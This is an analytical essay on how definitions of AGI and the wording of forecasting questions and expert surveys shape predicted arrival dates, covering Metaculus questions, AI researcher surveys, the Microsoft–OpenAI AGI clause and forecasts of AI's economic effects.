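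The game alone may not explain the late date. In late 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) showed a median of April 2026 for learning it in less than 30 minutes. That was almost 18 months before the median at the time for all four tests, even though the four-test question allows 100 hours for the game. A specialised program could pass the single test, so the gap may reflect the difficulty of passing all four with one system. However, only 62 people had answered, and learning to play may be easier than exploring every room.

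### The stricter "general AI" question

Metaculus's harder question also requires one unified system to pass every test. A market that copies its criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, describes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to identify it as a machine. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the other requirements as robotic ability and high scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and APPS, a set of programming problems. The robotic test is to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

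This Metaculus question is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The question can be too strict for some purposes, since AI that did every office job in the world would fail it if no robot could build the car. It can also be too weak for others, because a system could pass every test and still be unable to work independently enough to replace employees, according to Longterm Wiki.

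The two medians have moved very differently over the past year.

| | Late October 2025 | Late October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 17, 2027 | September 3, 2027 | 6 weeks earlier |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 8, 2030 | About 2 years 7 months earlier |
| Gap between the medians | 5 years 8 months | 3 years 2 months | 2 years 6 months shorter |

Most of the change in the harder question came after February 2026, when a copy saved by Longterm Wiki still showed April 2033. Forecasters evidently found the year's progress much faster than they had expected, yet the forecast for the easier question hardly changed. One explanation is that the easier question still needs a demonstration or a ruling on the word "unified", which better models do little to provide. Anyone who used its median to track the speed of AI progress would have missed most of the year's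 progress.

The names of the questions can mislead too. Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for "general AI". Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But a journalist who quoted all three numbers would seem to be reporting that superintelligence comes before general intelligence.

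### Why a list waits for its slowest item

If an AI system has to meet n requirements, it meets the definition at

T = max(T_1, T_2, …, T_n),

where T_i is the date when it first meets requirement *i*, assuming that it keeps its earlier abilities. The probability that T comes before a given year is the probability that all the requirements do.

Suppose each of four requirements has an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If they depend entirely on the same breakthrough, so that either all are met or none are, the chance is 80%. Other rules for combining the same requirements give very different probabilities.

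| Rule for counting as AGI | Chance by 2030 if independent | Chance by 2030 if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four requirements | 41% | 80% |
| Meets at least three | 82% | 80% |
| Meets at least one | 99.8% | 80% |

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI follows the last rule, since AI qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's conditions. The Metaculus questions follow the first rule. Two forecasters could agree on how likely each requirement is to be met and still be 59 percentage points apart because their definitions combine the requirements differently.

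Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, which suggests that real requirements are somewhere between independent and perfectly linked. But those correlations come mostly from computer-based tests of language models, so they are weak evidence that AI will become skilled at a video game or with a robot arm at the same time as it becomes skilled at mathematics.

A longer list of requirements also pushes the median later. If the dates for meeting four requirements are independent and normally distributed, with the same median and a standard deviation of three years, the chance that all four have been met reaches 50% when each has an 84% chance. That happens three years after the shared median. With ten requirements, each would need a 93% chance, and the delay would be four and a half years. An author who adds tests to exclude unimpressive achievements therefore also makes the forecast date later,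 perhaps without noticing.

One requirement often accounts for most of the uncertainty in a forecast. If three requirements are each 99% likely to be met by 2030 and the fourth is 50% likely, the joint probability is about 49%, and almost all the uncertainty is about the fourth. A question writer can find that requirement by asking for a separate forecast of each one before publishing the list. If the requirement expected to be met last is unimportant, such as playing a particular video game, the writer should replace it.

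Averaging scores is another way to stop one item from deciding the result. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that scores a system on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. According to the prediction market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. The market counts a system as AGI when its average exceeds 95%. A system with full marks on nine abilities would pass with just over half marks on the tenth, but fail if it lacked the tenth. That seems a sensible tolerance for a measure of overall progress, but employers would still need people for any job that depended heavily on the tenth ability.

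### Human-level intelligence as an overall judgement

Experts can also judge a system as a whole, without a list. In a comment published in Nature in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from computer science, linguistics and philosophy argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), with strong performance within them (depth). They accept that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People recognise general intelligence in each other from conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains, and they want to judge machines the same way.

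Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert performance such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best models had reached the first two, and that most people never reach the third. They also reject several common requirements for intelligence. Physical dexterity isn't needed, they argue, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Slow learning doesn't count against a model either, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year.

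On this approach, failing at *Montezuma's Revenge* would hardly matter, because nobody would call a person unintelligent for being bad at one video game. But it also gives the judges more freedom to move the standard. Daniel Story makes a complaint of this kind in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The Nature article starts from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics point out that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, it calls their objection anthropocentric. Story found this puzzling, since the starting definition was about humans too. A list written in advance would have made the change in the standard visible.

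The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour at all. In principle, a look-up table could store a good reply to every possible typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin thinks people are right to consider what they know about how an answer was produced, and that a human's answer is therefore better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a computer. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly traces the Nature claim to functionalism, a theory of mind on which consistently behaving as if intelligent is enough to count as intelligent.

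Maudlin has a good point about the word "intelligence", but it matters less to most people who need an arrival date. A look-up table that could do an accountant's work would replace the accountant whether or not it understood anything. Internal workings matter to an employer mainly because they affect how a system will behave in untested situations.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, gives some evidence of such hidden differences. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often matched, but people tended to hold back when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. A newspaper that tested only clear cases would not discover this difference until a doubtful case came up.

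Their other arguments are weaker. They cite small effects on productivity as evidence against general intelligence, but slow adoption could also explain them. They dismissed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly a rapid search through existing techniques. But they wrote before AI proved the local smoothing conjecture and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which are much harder to dismiss as obscure problems that few people had tried. Their complaint that models struggle with long tasks is also outdated, since models now often finish a day's programming work.

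The participants in this dispute want different kinds of definition, so more test results would not end it. Chen and colleagues judge AI by a broad range of behaviour, Maudlin wants to know how it works internally, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues want reliability in new situations as well as economic results. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about the Nature article, argues that the question itself is at fault, because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, and AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another.

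The overall approach has another drawback for forecasters, because a verdict that current models qualify doesn't establish when the first one did. A question could name its judges in advance and ask when two thirds of them will first agree that AGI exists. That would produce a date, but forecasters would then be predicting the judges' opinions as well as AI progress. Agreement among "industry experts" was meant to decide the betting market on weak AGI, and one would-be trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased.

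### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

AI companies have a financial interest in whether AGI has arrived. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording of this condition from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI said then that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. If it built AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover it.

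OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by its ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but a court would still have to decide how many kinds of work count as "most" and which humans the AI has to outperform. OpenAI stood to benefit from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so the two companies had reason to interpret the definition differently.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI contained a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors were entitled.

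Although accountants can count profits, the companies could still disagree about whether a system passes this test before it has earned them, because the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits. The amount also has little to do with intelligence. A modest system could earn $100 billion if enough people paid for it, and competitors could wipe out a brilliant system's profits by giving similar systems away. The test is a very poor definition of AGI, though it makes more sense as a way to ensure that investors get their return before their rights end.

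In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer end those rights just by announcing AGI, and the 2030 limit meant that at least one part of the agreement no longer depended entirely on AGI. But the panel would still need a standard to apply. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

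Two months later, they removed the threshold. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same terms on April 27. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap on the total. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20% and says the companies did not disclose the cap.

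An invented example shows why the companies might prefer an end date and a cap. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, a 20% share would be $10 billion. Under a rule that ended the payments at AGI, Microsoft would lose $10 billion if a panel chose 2028 instead of 2029, although experts could reasonably defend either year. With an end date and a cap, the companies need to agree only on the date and the amount paid.

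The amendment is good evidence that AGI was a poor trigger for payments between two companies with opposed interests. It is much weaker evidence that the companies had given up on the concept, because they had other reasons to renegotiate. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI before the amendment, and Microsoft had hinted that it might challenge OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business. The new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. The companies said the amendment would give them flexibility and certainty.

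A forecast of AGI may still be useful even though the clause ended. Ord, who is deciding whether to write another book, can tolerate being wrong by a year, an error that would cost Microsoft billions. He also has no opponent who would gain from disputing the date.

The fixed dates also can't fully replace the original clause. The 2019 licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, so it excluded the most powerful technology whenever OpenAI built it. Under the new terms, Microsoft will have rights to such a system for about three years if OpenAI builds it in 2029, but the licence will already have expired if OpenAI builds it in 2034.

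## Asking forecasters for a date and reading their answers

A planner who wants to know when AI will cross a threshold has to ask people for a forecast, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could write fixed dates into a contract. Forecasters' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI researchers answered two questions about nearly the same event and gave dates 69 years apart.

### Every task and every occupation

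Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results up to 2023. That year they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, from two of those venues. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions.

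The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) drew 1,714 answers. Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question on full automation of labor (FAOL), with 774 answers, was about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

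In every survey, researchers have put full automation of labor (FAOL) decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because occupations consist largely of tasks, and if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
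| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey had 1,580 respondents and a response rate of 10%. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Even the newest answers are two years old, so the table shows what researchers thought in 2024 or earlier.

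Answers to the two questions can also show different trends. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. A journalist who followed only FAOL would have reported that researchers had become far more doubtful about AI, even though the HLMI date had barely changed.

Who replied affects the date much less than the question's wording does. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. They also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, but far less than 69 years earlier.

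### Testing the explanations for the gap

Grace's team does not know what causes the gap. The statistical method may have produced it, because the published dates come from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the raw answers from 2023. Half of the respondents had estimated how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others had estimated the chance of arrival within a fixed number of years.

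| Question in 2023 | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The gap appears in both formats before any curve-fitting. The table also shows a smaller wording effect within HLMI. People asked how many years away a 50% chance was said 20, but people asked for the chance within 20 years said only 30%. After curve-fitting, the 50% date is 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 blends the two.

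Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several other explanations in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, but FAOL is still at 20% in 2051. If disasters explained the whole difference, respondents must have seen about a 60% chance of one that would hold AI back past 2051, since 0.4 × 50% = 20%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers were that pessimistic about the next 28 years, though a milder worry could explain a small part of the gap.

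The survey gives some evidence against another suggestion, that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Before forecasting FAOL, respondents named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in science (77), ahead of healthcare (56) and management (49), so most respondents don't seem to have been thinking of physical work. The choice of computing also looks odd now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

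Respondents may also have forecast adoption, even though the question explicitly told them to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, carefully separates the existence of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society, yet it wrongly describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment". Language models drafted most of that text and the human researchers checked it, so both missed the error. A researcher answering a survey for a $50 reward could easily have made the same mistake.

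The order of the questions is the explanation that best fits the evidence. People who forecast FAOL had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. FAOL depends on the slowest occupation to automate, and they already had a slow one in mind. HLMI likewise depends on the slowest task, but the question didn't prompt respondents to think of one. Grace's team could test this explanation by asking a random half of respondents about the same occupations before the HLMI question. If their HLMI date then moved by decades, question order would be the main cause.

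A survey could reduce confusion between what AI can do and how widely it is adopted by asking about each separately. Scott Alexander did this for his own forecasts on Astral Codex Ten after someone had misread his views. He gives dates for AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then separately estimates the delay until AI *does* half of them. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

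### One headline figure or two

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of one question and that the survey should report a single pooled answer. His own pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He expects readers to repeat only one number whatever the survey reports, and he has some evidence. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Someone who relied on those articles would usually learn that researchers expected human-level AI by 2047, but not that a similar group had said 2116.

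Pooling fixes that problem, but the resulting year, 2073, matches neither group's answer and depends on the decision to give the two questions equal weight. If respondents to one question were thinking about adoption, the pooled date mixes two events that a labour ministry needs to keep apart. Adamczewski can fairly reply that Grace's team already blends two formats whose answers are 17 years apart. He also prefers to report the range from 2048 to 2103 without the middle year, which seems wiser than choosing any of the three single dates.

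Even a pooled range doesn't show how much individuals disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% that AI would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048. For full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100, many answers were close to zero and many others were close to 100%. An average near 50% therefore reflects disagreement among respondents, few of whom think the odds are even.

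### The expert panel's conditional date

A more recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the panel's eighth survey round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

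The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote on the same page instead sets the threshold at beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Anyone who quoted the footnote would attach the panel's date to a harder test.

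The panelists forecast the arrival of such a system indirectly, by estimating the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed, and the year in which that would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

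The date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back.

| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Interpolating linearly between the known points gives a date in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. But the overall median must be later than the conditional median, and the gap can be much larger. If the experts had given only a 45% chance of agreement before 2100, their conditional median could still have been 2050, even though they thought agreement this century was less likely than not.

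Most of the panel's conditions are easier than HLMI's, since they leave out physical work, allow failure on a tenth of tasks and accept a higher cost. Yet the panel's date is later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2024. The two groups have different mixes of experts and were forecasting different events. The panel's vote comes only when the median panelist is convinced, which could be years after the first system qualifies. The institute has planned waves only up to 2028, so for nearly all of these dates the vote is hypothetical.

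Forecasters give much earlier dates when the definition is looser. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Half of the respondents therefore expected it by about 2029. The poll was small and surveyed different people from the panel, so the definition can't account for the whole difference of more than 20 years.

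Answers in the eighth wave also hint that experts think AI's largest effects could come before AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Their overall chance of agreement on AGI by 2039 was only about 20%. The comparison is rough, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. Even so, someone who took the panel's AGI date as the date of AI's greatest impact would be assuming something that many of the panelists don't believe.

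### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In an earlier wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

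Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey made people choose among three preset scenarios that each combined several outcomes. Suppose that in 2030 AI outcompetes every software engineer but has produced no new cancer treatment. A panelist might still pick "rapid" as the closest match. The chance that "rapid" is the closest of the three scenarios can be far higher than the chance that everything in it comes true.

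Another, plainer mistake was to treat the experts' answers as probabilities. Bouchard suspected that they weren't, and the writer titotal later explained why in detail. The institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning, and the same goes for scenarios.

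The 23% is weak evidence about probability, because two hypothetical experts with very different expectations could both give that answer. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", 49% "moderate" and 28% "slow", and so sees no chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will.

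The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and public summary, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The corrected wording describes what the experts were forecasting. The eighth wave's AGI question avoids the confusion because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote. It still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about other people's opinions.

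### What happens to a forecast when it becomes a year

A reporter could honestly quote any of several years from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but any single year would leave out much of the forecast.

| Year in the headline | Its place in Kokotajlo's forecast | Chance he gives that the AI has *not* arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Start of the 80% interval | 90% |
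| 2028 | Most likely single year | 73% |
| 2030 | Median | 50% |
| After 2050 | End of the 80% interval | 10% |

The median is usually the best of these, but readers tend to assume a narrower range of dates than the forecaster means. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that almost everyone would understand "four years" as "between three and five years". Kokotajlo's median falls in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033, yet he gives that whole term only a 35% chance. Ord's own median of 2038 would mislead readers even more, since his 80% interval is nearly a century long. He thinks a sensible policymaker who understood either forecast would conclude that the AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now.

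Ord also suspects that some arguments about timelines are really about which part of a distribution to mention. People worried about catastrophe say that the world *could* change within a few years, because even a modest chance of that matters a lot. More conservative forecasters say that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both statements are true of Ord's forecast.

This kind of simplification has hurt the scenario *AI 2027* most. Its name dates from when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. By the time he and his co-authors were writing it, his median had moved later, and 2027 had become an example of an early arrival. Ord says that many media outlets nevertheless reported the scenario as a precise prediction. He expects some people to treat its authors as discredited if 2027 passes without incident, because the public takes a named year as the point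 when it can start complaining. The press is only partly to blame, since the authors chose a title with a year in it.

That verdict would be unfair. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, while a sceptic might have given 1%. If nothing arrives, Kokotajlo had given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. If Kokotajlo had given a 90% chance of arrival, as the headlines implied, he would have given the actual outcome only a 10% chance, and the factor would be almost ten.

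His median would also move later without any bad news about AI. He gave a 10% chance to the period up to 2027, so if that period passed without transformative AI, he would have to rescale the other 90% to add up to 100%. His new median would be the year that used to have a cumulative chance of 55%, which is about 2031. Readers who see the date move back by a year may think the forecaster is making excuses, although his original forecast implied the change.

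A newspaper could avoid all this with a few more words by saying that Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050.

### Whether short timelines went with better forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but one way to judge forecasters is to check their recent predictions about smaller things. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025, and found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

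The median forecasts were good on some benchmarks and poor on events outside the laboratory.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
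| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

People with shorter timelines predicted higher benchmark scores. But a person can expect rapid benchmark progress and still have a long timeline if they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades for roughly that reason. A year of benchmark results can't show whether he is right, because he and his opponents might have predicted the same scores.

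The finding also covers a narrow range of opinion. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited people mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so most of the "long" group would have been among the early forecasters in Grace's surveys. The result is not evidence that people who expect HLMI in 2035 forecast as well as people who expect it in 2100.

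In comparisons across a wider range of forecasters, those who expected faster progress were more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

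These results are a reason to move capability dates earlier, but a much weaker reason to move the date of mass unemployment. A forecaster who was right about mathematics may know nothing about how quickly hospitals and law firms change. In the 2025 survey, the same people who forecast the FrontierMath result to within a percentage point were wrong by a factor of two about revenue and, in the opposite direction, by a factor of three about public concern.

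## Getting from an arrival date to its effects

Forecasting growth or jobs from an arrival date requires a second forecast, of what AI that capable would do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the two forecasts separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They think debates about AI and the economy often merge the questions of how far AI will advance, what that would do to growth and employment, and how governments should respond.

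### Three scenarios for 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants first estimated which of three scenarios would best match AI in 2030.

| Scenario | Office work | Physical work | Economists' average probability |
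|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | Robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents | Robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

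The scenarios describe whether AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Even if it can, regulation or habit could keep firms from using it. By late 2026, AI often finished programming tasks that take a day or more, so the slow scenario already looks too slow, at least for software.

Respondents then forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They first gave an overall forecast based on everything they believed, then one assuming each scenario. The difference between an economist's overall forecast and their rapid-progress forecast shows how much they would revise the overall forecast if very capable AI arrived.

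### Growth and work after rapid progress

The table gives each group's median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Annual growth 2045–2049, overall | Annual growth 2045–2049, if rapid | Participation 2050, overall | Participation 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
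| AI industry and policy professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

All four groups expect rapid progress to raise growth and lower labor force participation, but none forecasts growth near the 20 to 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The economists' forecasts still imply large changes. With rapid progress, the American economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. Participation would be 4.2 percentage points lower than in the slow scenario, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population.

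The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity did. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce output in the rapid scenario.

The surveyed economists also expect slow adoption. Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24.2% of work hours that year and 62% in 2050. Someone who thinks firms would adopt such AI within two years should expect much larger effects from the same arrival date.

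The ranges around the medians are also wide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' 80% intervals for 2050 after rapid progress as 1 to 7% for growth and 45.5 to 61% for participation. The ends of the participation range differ by more than 40 million people. A labour ministry that knew only that rapid progress was coming could not tell whether it needed a larger retraining budget or a new way of supporting a fifth of its adults.

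### Models in which growth explodes

In some economic models, AI that can do everything people can leads to far faster growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews two ways this could happen.

AI could remove the shortage of workers. At present, a firm that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone gains less output from each additional machine. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and the economy can grow as fast as its stock of machines. If $100 of machines produced $40 of output a year, owners reinvested half of that output, and 5% of the machines wore out each year, the economy would grow by 15% a year.

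AI could also do the research that makes machines better, and growth would then keep accelerating. Suppose each doubling of output also doubles the growth rate. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, and so on. These periods add up to 40 years, after which output would be infinite. Land, energy or something else would run out first, but growth could become extremely fast before then.

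Karger and colleagues also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. So even two people who take explosive growth seriously think such AI might not be enough to cause it.

A common objection is that the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from those it can. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. As a simple illustration, suppose that total output is the harmonic mean of the output of all tasks, and that people do every task at first. If machines then do half of the tasks in unlimited quantities, and the workers move to the other half, total output rises fourfold and stops there. If machines do 90% of tasks, it rises a hundredfold, and only full automation removes the limit. Because the last few tasks matter so much, a definition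 of AGI that allows AI to fail at a tenth of tasks leaves the size of its effect on growth very uncertain.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data since 1950. In the model, automation accelerates growth, but output per person is only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. Automation speeds up in the model because machines also take over some of the research that improves machines, but Jones and Tonetti based the strength of this effect on the historical record. The model therefore describes a gradual acceleration and doesn't show what would happen if a system that could do almost everything arrived in 2030.

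### Cunningham's view that the dispute is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham's draft *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. He thinks they differ mainly because forecasters expect different AI, and concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). He thinks forecasters disagree much less about how fast AI spreads or how well it can replace human services. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also names three questions that divide forecasters, starting with which jobs AI can automate.

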